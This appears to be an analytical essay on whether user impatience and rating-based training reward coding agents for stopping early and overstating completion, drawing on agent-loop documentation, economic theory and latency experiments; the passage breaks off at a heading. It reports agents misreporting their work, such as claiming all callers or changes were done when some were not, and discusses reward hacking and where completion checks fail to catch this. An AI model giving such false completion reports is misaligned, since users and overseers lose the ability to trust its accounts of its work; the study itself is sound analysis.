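# Does user impatience reward AI agents that claim to be finished too early?

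## How a coding agent decides it is finished, and what is being claimed

A coding agent is a large language model that works through a software task in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands, until it stops and reports back to the user. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot CLI from GitHub. People give them anything from a one-line fix to a whole application, and often do something else while the agent works. Sometimes the agent reports that it has finished the whole task when part of it is still undone.

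One proposed cause of agents claiming to be finished too early is user impatience. People dislike waiting, so an agent that returns sooner pleases them, and companies tune their agents on signs of what pleases people. If this is right, the tuning rewards agents for stopping early and calling the job complete.

### The loop and how it ends

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers make it act by running it in a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and limits. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as opening a file or running a terminal command. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and one harness can run different models.

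*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which answers with either a tool call or a message for the user. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model ends the run by writing a message with no tool call.

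Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then writes one sentence saying that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. The loop ends because that sentence comes without a tool call.

By default, the model decides when to end the run. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for Copilot CLI, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop". Copilot CLI emits one signal whenever the loop ends and a different one only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. In autopilot mode, which runs without a person at the keyboard, a loop that ends without the second signal triggers an automatic message telling the model to keep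 going. This catches a model that stops without marking the task complete, but not one that marks an unfinished task complete, since both signals come from the model's own behaviour. Claude Code's labels have the same gap. A run that hits a cap on turns or spending gets an error label, while one that the model ends normally gets the label "success", even if the agent skipped a third of the work.

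Users can have a second model check whether the agent is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) introduces a command, /goal, with which the user states what "done" means. Each time the working model tries to stop, a second model compares the state of the work with that condition and can send the working model back to continue. Anthropic says the working model then no longer has to decide what is "good enough" and end the loop early. However, according to Anthropic, the second model reads only what has appeared in the conversation and does not run commands or open files.

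Each pass through the loop adds to latency, the time a user waits. Latency can mean the wait for the first words of a reply or for the whole task. With agents, the wait for the whole task is usually the long one, and it grows with each tool call. Many products have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts and so trades time and cost against quality.

### Twelve callers

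Suppose a programmer changes a function that issues invoices so that it requires a currency as input. Twelve other places in the code call this function, and she asks an agent to update all of them to supply the currency. The agent searches the code, edits eight of the calls, and runs the tests. The tests pass because none of them exercises the other four calls, and the agent then writes its final report.

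She will probably read only the report. She could count eight edits in the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but that record may run to hundreds of entries. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their main account of what changed. The work itself is separate from both the report and the transcript. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

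The request can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Callers updated | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 12 | "All twelve callers now pass a currency." |
| Honestly partial | 8 | "Eight callers are done. The four in the refunds code still need changing." |
| Silently partial | 8 | "I updated callers in billing and checkout, and the tests pass." |
| Falsely claimed complete | 8 | "All callers are updated, and the tests pass." |

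The last three are all cases of early stopping, where the run ended before the agent had done all the requested work. Only the last is a false completion claim, a report that presents work as done when the transcript or the state of the system shows otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' file reviews in nearly the same way. It groups silent gaps and false claims together as "misleading", and most incomplete reviews in its tests fell into this group.

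Real runs also fall into these categories. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a model, qwen3.7-max, that received a research task with several stages and stopped after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiment. The model stopped very early but was honest about its progress, reporting in its last message that it had completed the first stage and was ready for the next instruction. In a case from Yang and colleagues, the agent's report was inaccurate. The task was to give users a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, the build passed, and the agent reported that "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

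An agent can make a false claim without intending to deceive. Suppose it reports that it updated every caller of a function, but it edited only eight of twelve. If its search listed all twelve, its own transcript contradicts the report. If the search missed four because they call the function under a different name, the report is equally false, but only checking the code would reveal the error. Smyth and colleagues count only the first kind, claims contradicted by evidence already in the agent's context. The second kind looks more like a failure of search than of reporting.

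### How training could affect when an agent stops

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, warns that the method cannot get started if every attempt fails, and that tasks should be "guess-proof", because a lucky guess rewards bad reasoning. Smyth and colleagues add that training often assigns one score to a whole run. Anything the agent did during a high-scoring run can then become more likely, including a careless search or an exaggerated final message.

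A grader is the program, model or person that scores a run. A grader program might run tests, for example. Graders in OpenAI's system return a number from 0 to 1 and can give partial credit. The score for the twelve-callers run depends on the grader. One that counts updated callers gives 8/12, or about 0.67. A test suite that covers only the eight updated callers gives 1. A grader that reads only the final report may well score "all callers are updated" higher than "eight are done", even though the code is the same. Training with that last grader would teach reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

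A preference vote is a user's choice between two answers shown side by side. Companies use these votes to rank or train models. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), the winning answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Its *Lecture 8* describes preferences as a tool for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. The task with the twelve callers does have a right answer, but a voter who compares two final reports without opening the code is judging the reports rather than the code, and may also be influenced by which report arrived first.

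### The claim as a chain

The argument that impatience rewards unfinished work has five links.

1. Users dislike waiting.
2. At the time they judge the work, they often cannot tell finished from unfinished.
3. Their reactions enter product metrics, preference votes and implicit feedback, meaning signals from behaviour such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up.
4. Companies train models on these signals, or use them to select which models to release.
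5. Agents therefore stop earlier and overstate what they did.

The argument needs all five links, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a laboratory study in which people rate slow answers lower supports the first link but does not show whether any company trains on such ratings.

I would expect the second link to be the weakest for experienced programmers and the strongest for people who cannot read code.

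Whether impatience rewards early stopping depends on the detection rate, the share of hidden gaps that a user notices before rating, accepting or paying for the work. A programmer who spots the four missing callers has to send the agent back and wait again. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded the problem. The median case took three more user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Impatient users who notice gaps therefore have good reason to punish early stopping, and impatience favours unfinished work only where users miss enough of the gaps.

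The third and fourth links concern what happens inside companies. Anthropic writes in its article on evals that production monitoring, user research and A/B tests (which give different versions to different users and compare the results) help it improve Claude Code, so information from users does influence the product. This does not establish how much weight Anthropic gives to speed, or whether it uses that information to train the model as well as to design the harness.

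The fifth link joins two behaviours, stopping early and claiming to be finished, that need separate explanations. Users' dislike of waiting could by itself produce an agent that updates eight of the twelve callers and reports that it updated eight. For the agent to claim all twelve, the honest report must also score worse than the false one. The second link explains why it would. If the user cannot see the four missed callers, she learns of them only when the agent mentions them, and the agent then gets less approval than if it had stayed silent.

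### Rival explanations

Four other causes could produce much the same behaviour, and several may operate at once.

Graders that cannot check hard work could reward false claims of completion even if no user is impatient. Smyth and colleagues point out that as tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. They cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which attributes the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports, in which case training never rewards doing the work over merely reporting it. Their experiments do not test either cause. If graders are the cause, false claims should be most common where work is hardest to check, and they should appear even in models that were never trained on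 users' reactions.

Limits on context length may also cause early stopping. A model can take in only so much text in one call, its context window, and the transcript grows with every step. An engineer at Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which some models start wrapping up as they approach what they take to be their limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this strongly, and starting fresh sessions with handover notes solved the problem. The later Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it. Harnesses that summarise older parts of a long session to save space can also lose specific early instructions, possibly including "all twelve callers". But in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents left files unopened even though the input files fitted within every model's context window. Context length therefore cannot explain all early stopping, although a model that misjudges its limit might still stop short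 of it.

The provider's wish to save computing costs is harder to separate from user impatience, because both favour shorter runs. Bolin writes that running the model costs far more than network traffic and is the main target of Codex's efficiency work. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee saves money on every step its agent skips. Suppose a company trains its agent with a length penalty, which deducts more reward the more tokens, tool calls or turns the agent uses. Only evidence about why the company chose the penalty could show whether it wanted happier users or smaller bills.

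Lack of ability can also lead an agent to claim it is finished too early. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, using models available in November 2025. Failures increased as the number of files grew, and agents sometimes forgot to carry a change through to every component, as in the twelve-callers problem. Newer models may do better. The Anthropic engineer also found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

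An agent that is simply bad at recognising when it is finished should sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late, and there is evidence that agents do stop late. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of agents' runs on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software issues, and later tested each version. In successful runs in their main settings, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps came after the code already passed the benchmark's tests. Agents spent most of those steps checking their work and looking around the repository. This counts against any theory that training has taught agents to stop as soon as they can. However, some of the checking was sensible, since the agents could not see the benchmark's tests. Also, in many of these runs the first edit was already a complete fix, so the agent had no long list of similar items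 to work through and could not skip the last few without saying so.

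## Economic theory: when dislike of waiting rewards unfinished work

Suppose the agent working on the twelve callers could either update all of them in 30 minutes or stop after 10 minutes with eight done and report that it had finished. Whether the programmer rates the complete run higher depends on how much she minds waiting and how likely she is to notice the four missing callers. Simple algebra can show how these two factors trade off and what training on her ratings would reward, but not whether any company trains on them.

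### A model of the user's rating

Let waiting cost the user c points of satisfaction per minute. A full run takes T1 minutes and an early stop takes T0. If the agent stops early and claims to have finished, the user notices the gap before rating with probability a, the detection rate. Noticing it lowers her rating by D points. Leaving aside whatever the two runs have in common, the full run gets an average rating of −cT1 and the early stop gets −cT0 − aD. The early stop therefore comes out ahead when

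c(T1 − T0) > aD.

The left side is the waiting she avoids, and the right side is the penalty for the gap multiplied by the chance that she notices it. With illustrative values of T1 = 30, T0 = 10, c = 1 and D = 100, stopping early saves 20 points of waiting and loses 100a points on average, so it scores higher whenever users notice fewer than 20% of gaps. If they notice 10%, it averages −20 points, compared with −30 for the full run.

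Now suppose every gap eventually leaves the user 100 points worse off, whether or not she notices it in time. Stopping early gains her 20 points but loses her 100, a net loss of 80 per task. If she notices 10% of gaps in time, her average rating still rises by 10 points.

Stopping early can be the right choice. If the last four callers are in code she plans to delete next week, finishing them may be worth less to her than 20 minutes. The harmful cases are those where the time saved is worth less than the missing work but more than the expected penalty.

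The 20% threshold is sensitive to the numbers:

| Situation | Value of time saved | D | Early stop wins if users notice fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 | 100 | 20% of gaps |
| User does other work meanwhile (c = 0.2) | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Longer task, early stop saves 60 minutes | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| User easily forgives a gap she notices | 20 | 25 | 80% |

The second row describes many people who use coding agents, since they leave the agent running and do something else. Impatience has little effect on them. The case in the last row may also be common, since the median repair in Yang and colleagues' records took only about five and a half minutes of agent time.

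Treating every minute of waiting as equally bad is a simplification. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a model of how to price AI services, buyers differ in how much they mind delay, and each has a maximum latency they will tolerate. Such limits can make a quick answer the better one. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave valid answers on time when many requests shared one processor. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers that used extended thinking were valid and on time. With 56, only 1.4% were, while every fast answer still arrived on time.

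Preference votes also change the threshold. In an average of ratings, one angry user can outweigh several mildly pleased ones, but every vote counts equally, however strongly the voter feels. If users prefer the quicker run unless they notice the gap, stopping early wins most votes whenever they notice fewer than half of the gaps, which raises the threshold in the base case from 20% to 50%. But users may spot the gap more easily when they see a complete answer next to an incomplete one.

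### What impatience rewards by itself

The agent could also stop after 10 minutes, admit that four callers remain, and take a rating penalty of H for the admitted gap. This honest partial run gets −cT0 − H, and the false claim gets −cT0 − aD. Both take 10 minutes, so the penalty for waiting cancels out. The false claim gets a higher rating than the honest report when aD is less than H, however impatient the user is.

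If the missing callers matter little and H is 15, the honest partial run scores −25 and beats the full run's −30, so impatience rewards stopping early and saying so. A false claim would beat the honest partial run only if users noticed fewer than 15% of gaps. If users noticed every gap, the false claim would score −110, the worst of the three. An agent that updated all twelve callers in 10 minutes would score −10 and beat them all. Impatience alone therefore rewards faster work and sometimes honest partial work, but it rewards false claims only when detection is also weak.

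Weak detection can reward false claims even when users don't mind waiting. Suppose the agent cannot finish the job however long it runs, and H, the penalty for admitting the problem, is 60. If users notice half of all gaps, the average penalty for a false claim would be 50, which is less than H. This fits the explanation that agents overclaim when they can't do the work.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, finds a similar split between the effects of missing verification and the cost of latency in a model of an AI agent that earns a bonus for success. Missing verification creates the incentive for false reports, because the agent's best report is then always "success", whatever happened. When latency is more costly, the best configuration instead uses a smaller model and less thinking.

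### Older theory on speed, quality and hidden gaps

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines the general problem of rewarding one thing while failing to measure another. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, or several aspects of one task, and the employer sees only noisy signals of how each is going. If output is easy to count but its quality is hard to measure, paying by the piece can lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the rewards should be for any other activity that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist.

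It is easy to measure how long a coding agent takes but hard to measure how complete its work is. The theory therefore implies that companies should reward speed only weakly until they can measure completeness, though it provides no evidence that they reward speed more strongly than that. The comparison with workers is also imperfect, because effort is a burden to Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, while a language model does not get tired. Something in training has to discourage effort instead, such as a length penalty or low ratings for slow runs.

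They also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For AI agents, this supports having a separate model check the work, with no reward for finishing the check quickly.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for services that buyers lack the expertise to judge, even afterwards. An agent's code is a credence good to someone who cannot read it, at least until something breaks. But the 1973 article was about sellers who do too much. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) recounts its example of a customer who can tell that the repair fixed the car but not whether all of it was necessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions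 this problem along with another that corresponds to unfinished work, in which the customer pays for a service that the expert never provided.

How the seller charges determines which kind of cheating is profitable. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent paid per token, the small unit of text in which models read and write, gains by being wordy and overthinking simple problems, and may secretly switch to a cheaper model. Under a flat monthly fee, the seller is tempted to do too little. A company that sells the same model both ways has reasons to pad the work and to skip some of it, and the theory does not settle which incentive is stronger.

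Economists also disagree about whether credence goods must lead to fraud. Chiu and Karni model two repair shops with queues, whose customers differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them. In their model, every equilibrium involves some fraud, and the amount depends on the length of the queues. Emons (1997) shows in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that honest equilibria can exist, because buyers can work out sellers' incentives from prices and market shares.

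In *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, Anand, Paç and Veeraraghavan (2011) model services whose quality improves with the time spent on each customer. Customers in the model weigh quality, delay and price, and adding more competing servers makes the servers slower and the price higher. Customers' dislike of delay does not lead competing servers to offer faster, worse service, probably because customers also consider quality when they choose. The result applies only loosely to agents, because those customers queue behind other people, whereas an agent's user mostly waits for her own task to run.

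Software companies have long sold products they knew they would have to fix. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) explain in *Sell First, Fix Later* why this can be profitable. A patch costs about the same to produce however many customers install it, so a vendor has an incentive to release a buggier product early and repair it later, when the market is larger. Even so, the monopolist in their model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In their 2003 working paper, which adds a competitor, the firm that offers customers more value releases earlier, with more bugs, and invests more in patches. Customers gain because they can use the product sooner.

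The four missing callers are a different kind of defect because they exist in one programmer's code. No patch can fix them for everyone, and nobody will repair them until someone notices. The patching argument applies better to the agent itself, since a company can release a model that tends to stop early and correct that for all its users in the next version.

### Reputation, expert buyers and pricing

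A provider that leaves work unfinished may lose customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when that threat is enough to keep a firm honest. An honest firm earns a profit every period, while a cheating firm makes a larger profit once and then loses its customers. If the interest rate per period is r, honesty is more profitable as long as the one-off profit is less than (1 + r)/r times the regular profit, or 21 times at 5% interest. If competition has pushed prices down to cost, the firm has no regular profit to lose, and in their model it always cheats.

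Klein and Leffler assume that buyers discover the quality after purchase and tell every other buyer at no cost. But a user may not discover a gap in an agent's work for months. Suppose a provider earns 1 on each honest task and saves another 1 by stopping early. Each future task is worth 5% less to the provider than the one before. The user leaves for good the first time she notices a gap, and the chance that she notices is a on each task. Serving her honestly is worth 20 in total. Cheating her on every task is worth 2/(1 − 0.95(1 − a)), which exceeds 20 only if a is below about 5%.

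Reputation can therefore discourage false claims with much weaker detection than ratings need, because a regular user has many chances to notice. If she has a 10% chance of catching a gap in each task, she has an 88% chance of catching at least one over 20 tasks. But her rating for today's task doesn't reflect the chance that she will later leave. When detection is between 5% and 20%, the false claims in these examples raise the provider's ratings but lose it money. A company that trained on such ratings would hurt itself, and might not find out until customers left.

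*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from AI model providers, decide how much hidden effort to spend checking them, and resell them to users. Its definition of hallucination includes falsely claiming to have performed an action. Users who receive a hallucination leave. Firms check answers only if they expect repeat business, and then they check more when a larger share of users has a lot to lose from errors. These results depend on the assumption that users observe every failure.

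Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, considers a provider that tries to save capacity by serving a weaker model. In one example, the strong model takes 100 milliseconds per request and always satisfies the user. The weak model takes 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time, and 80% of dissatisfied users try again. Including retries, the weak model takes about 115 milliseconds per task, so it uses 15% more capacity than the strong one. But if users noticed only one failure in five, fewer would retry, and the same calculation gives about 66 milliseconds. The provider would then save a third of its capacity by serving the weaker model, even though the model fails just as often.

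Expert buyers help because they notice more. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. They also cite a field experiment in Athens, where taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who did not know the best route. Experts may protect other users too, if a company trains one model on everyone's ratings. Suppose programmers notice 60% of gaps and everyone else notices 10%. Average detection then reaches the 20% threshold once programmers supply a fifth of the ratings. Novices would lose this protection if the company tuned a separate version for them.

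However, users have less reason to check an agent that is usually right. If a minute is worth one point, a five-minute check that catches every 100-point gap is worthwhile only when more than 5% of tasks have gaps. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a related result for people a company pays to correct an AI's errors. If their pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep them making an effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% would mean paying them roughly ten times as much. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining gaps as agents improve.

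Quick automatic checks could prevent this. A check that takes half a minute of the user's time is worth running even if only 1% of tasks have gaps. Combining several weak checks can also help. Su notes that if the checks are independent, the chance that a false claim gets past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Two checks that each catch 11% of false claims together catch about 21%, just above the threshold in the base case. But independence is hard to achieve. A test suite that never runs the refunds code and a second model that reads only the results of those tests will miss the same four callers.

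Su also treats this escape probability as a ceiling on the share of success claims that are false, which is too optimistic for hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails 90 of 100 tasks but claims success on all 100, and the checks catch 80% of the false claims. Of the 28 claims that pass the checks, 18 are false, which is 64% rather than the supposed ceiling of 20%.

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for results instead of tokens or time. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) presents such contracts as the main economic tool for aligning incentives when someone delegates work. But somebody still has to judge the result. Suppose a buyer pays 100 if she accepts a task as finished, and the last part of the task costs the provider 20 in computing. Stopping early saves the provider 20 but loses it 100a on average, where a is the chance that the buyer notices the gap, so stopping early is profitable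 if she notices fewer than 20% of gaps. This is the same threshold as in the rating model, with the provider's costs replacing the user's impatience.

Such contracts also affect companies more directly than models. *Teaming Up with AI* acknowledges that treating agents as if they wanted money partly conflates them with their providers. In an experiment with 240 runs, Su found that wording a prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on verified success. Payment would affect when an agent stops only if the company changed how it trains or configures the agent.

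Companies can also sell speed separately. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users bid for faster service when computing capacity is short. An impatient customer can pay for priority and receive the same work sooner. Priority shortens a request's time in the queue but does not change the number of steps the task needs.

### What would decide between them

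The same inequality applies when a test suite, rather than a user, grades the work. If a is the share of gaps the suite catches, and a length penalty replaces the user's dislike of waiting, training would favour early stopping under the same condition. So if agents stop early where detection is weak, that does not show that impatient users are the cause.

To find out whether impatience outweighs its correctives, a company would need to measure separately how much users dislike waiting and how much they penalise gaps in the work. Research on call centres shows how this could be done. *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers* separated the effect of service quality from that of pickup speed by using a system that passed callers through three groups with different service quality. Private customers were more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to speed than business customers.

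For agents, a company could estimate c by delaying finished work by a random few minutes and measuring how much ratings fall. Estimating a and D requires runs with known gaps. The company could find these by auditing a sample of ordinary runs, since planting gaps in paying customers' code would be hard to justify. It could then check which gaps users had noticed before rating the work. Showing test users an honest report and a false one about the same partial work would give H. The effect on reputation would take longer to measure because the company would have to follow users for months to see whether those who discovered a gap late stopped using the product.

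## Experiments on how waiting changes users' judgments and behaviour

Robert Miller suggested limits on computer response times in back-and-forth exchanges with people as early as 1968. Designers later settled on about a tenth of a second for a response to feel instant, one second to preserve the user's train of thought, and ten seconds before attention drifts. Web companies then measured the effect of delay by deliberately slowing their own sites. Google delayed search results for one group of users and compared them with a control group, as Brutlag (2009) describes in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*. It used the number of searches per user as a measure of satisfaction. Delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced that number by 0.2 to 0.6%, according to Google Research's *Speed Matters*, and the reduction grew the longer users experienced the delay.

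Language models take seconds or minutes to answer, and their answers are harder to judge than a page of search results. Experiments with these models mainly test the first link in the chain, that users dislike waiting. Some also show whether that dislike affects how users vote, which is part of the third link. Nobody trained a model on the results, so the experiments can't rule out any of the rival explanations for early stopping.

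### Delays before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chat assistant and three short tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a draft email. Each reply started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then appeared at the same pace. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the assistant's text. Contrary to what impatience would suggest, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also found the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. Ratings of trust did not differ.

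The participants' comments help explain this. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. But these participants were paid and had to finish the tasks, so they could not easily quit when the assistant was slow.

Delay did more harm in a study of spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. Among characters that gave no sign of activity while preparing a reply, participants rated those that took 6.5 seconds as less competent than those that took 1.5 seconds, and were less willing to talk to them again. When asked for their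 favourite character, 31 of the 54 participants chose one that had replied after 1.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance. Filling the wait with a phrase like "Hmm, let's see..." made the reply seem quicker but did not reliably improve the other ratings.

The two settings probably explain much of the difference. People in conversation usually answer each other within a second, so several seconds of silence suggest something has gone wrong. Someone typing to a chatbot expects a pause and may take it as a sign of care. A coding agent is closer to the chatbot, since it works in text and usually shows some of its steps.

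### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

People may value a service more when they can see it working. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people could prefer a site that made them wait while it displayed its work to one that returned identical results instantly. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) recount in *Worth the Wait?*, showing the search made a difference, but the number of sites actually searched did not. Even with the work on display, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds.

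Chen and colleagues found a natural test of this idea on compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie. The answers normally stream, meaning the text appears as the model writes it.

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered for someone else, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a fresh one. The programmers meant the replay to look like streaming, but a server bug cut its pauses short. The median replay therefore filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

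This lottery came close to a controlled experiment. The share of replays changed over time and differed between questions, so Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question and adjusted for the week. Among answers by the same model to the same question, replays had no clear connection with the time of day, the visitor's experience or the side of the screen where the answer appeared. Replayed and fresh answers differed in length by only about 1%. The main weakness is that Chen and colleagues had to work out which answers had been eligible for the draw by using public records that omit some conversations.

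A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points among decisive votes, those that picked a winner. The site's designers had expected that users might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown at once. These texts won 57% of such votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. This second comparison was not itself randomised, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation.

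Voters could add labels to explain their votes. For identical text, they were 23 points less likely to call the instant version complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters chose the labels along with the vote, so the labels may be justifications for a preference rather than separate judgments of the text.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The penalty remained when they excluded questions that depended on the date, for which stored answers could have been out of date. The contrast between an instant answer and one that a model was still writing explained part of the penalty. When both answers were replays, they still received fewer thumbs-up, but the drop was about half as large. The data do not show whether voters thought less work had gone into the instant answers or found streamed text easier to read.

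The change in how complete the answers seemed is the result most relevant to unfinished work. Voters could read both answers in full, but they described the same text differently depending on how it arrived. This is some evidence for the second link in the chain, that users often cannot tell finished work from unfinished work. But it also suggests a pressure against stopping early. If people judge agents in the same way, an agent that returns very quickly may look less thorough than it was, and one that visibly works for longer may get credit for work it did not do.

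That conclusion goes well beyond these data. Many of the repeated questions were short, such as asking for the capital of France, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. Replays also appeared almost instantly, whereas even an agent that stops early usually takes much longer and shows some activity while it works.

### Answers slowed by busy servers

The lottery compared instant answers with streamed ones. In a second study, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 conversations on compar:IA from February 2025 to May 2026 to examine what happens when a streamed answer takes longer than usual. Difficult questions often lead to long answers, which take more time, so comparing slow answers with fast ones would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how long each answer took relative to what was normal for that model and answer length.

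They then looked for days on which a particular model was slow for everyone. Visitors who happened to get that model on those days waited longer for reasons that had little to do with their question. The method assumes that a busy server affects visitors only by making them wait longer for a response. That is not quite certain, because a busy server can also slow the rest of the site, and models wrote somewhat less reasoning text on busy days.

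Voters did not detectably favour slower answers. On busy days, doubling an answer's time lowered its chance of winning by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This rules out a large benefit from seeming to deliberate, but not a moderate penalty for slowness. A calculation that did not adjust for which model appeared on the left gave a penalty of about 4.6 points per doubling, only just distinguishable from zero.

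Other results also hint that speed helped a little. Slower answers drew slightly more thumbs-down. On science and technology questions, probably the closest topic to programming, an answer that took twice as long as expected won about 2.4 percentage points less often. That figure comes from an exploratory breakdown of ten topics and uses all variation in speed, not only the variation caused by busy servers. Votes were much more strongly associated with length than with speed. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of nearly 10 percentage points in its chance of winning, even though longer answers take more time to write.

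Waiting had a clearer effect on whether people continued the conversation. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from unusually slow answers. Across the fastest eight tenths of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who continued varied by less than half a point. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

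Those 111 seconds are as long as some short agent runs, but the comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues measured slowness against what was normal for the model and the text. People in the slowest group were therefore waiting much longer than such an answer usually takes, whereas someone who gives an agent a large task expects to wait for minutes. The study also found no reliable effect on whether people returned to the site within a week, so it is unclear whether slow answers drive them away permanently.

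Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they let it record their conversations. Unlike compar:IA's visitors, these users talked to one model at a time and did not vote. The study covered 4,378,514 replies, which took a median of 6 seconds. The researchers compared models in use during the same hour to account for times when the whole service was busy. A reply that took about twice as long as expected lowered the chance that the user would send another message by roughly one percentage point, from an average of 39%.

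The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but for GPT-4-class models the estimate based on busy hours was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the drop occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, which differs from the timing in compar:IA. The WildChat results therefore support a general negative effect of waiting, but they do not show how long people wait before losing patience.

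### What votes and continued use would reward

A vote on compar:IA compares two answers, so a delay that slows both cannot change which one wins, but it does affect whether the user asks another question. Training a model only on votes like these would therefore put little pressure on it to be quick, and might encourage it to write more, while selecting models by how often people continued would favour faster ones.

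Data on continued use is also easier to collect than votes. Every conversation either continues or ends, but visitors cast a final vote in only 36% of the compar:IA conversations. Continued use is an ambiguous signal, though, because people also stop when they have what they need. With coding agents, it could even reward unfinished work. If the programmer notices that four of her twelve callers still need updating, she sends another message, and a company that counted messages as a sign of success would give the incomplete run more credit than the complete one.

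For the model of ratings in the previous section, these experiments help estimate how much waiting lowers a rating, but not how often users notice a gap or how much a noticed gap lowers the rating. None of them compared a complete answer with a deliberately incomplete one, so they cannot show whether the time saved by stopping early would outweigh the missing work.

### Speed in coding arenas

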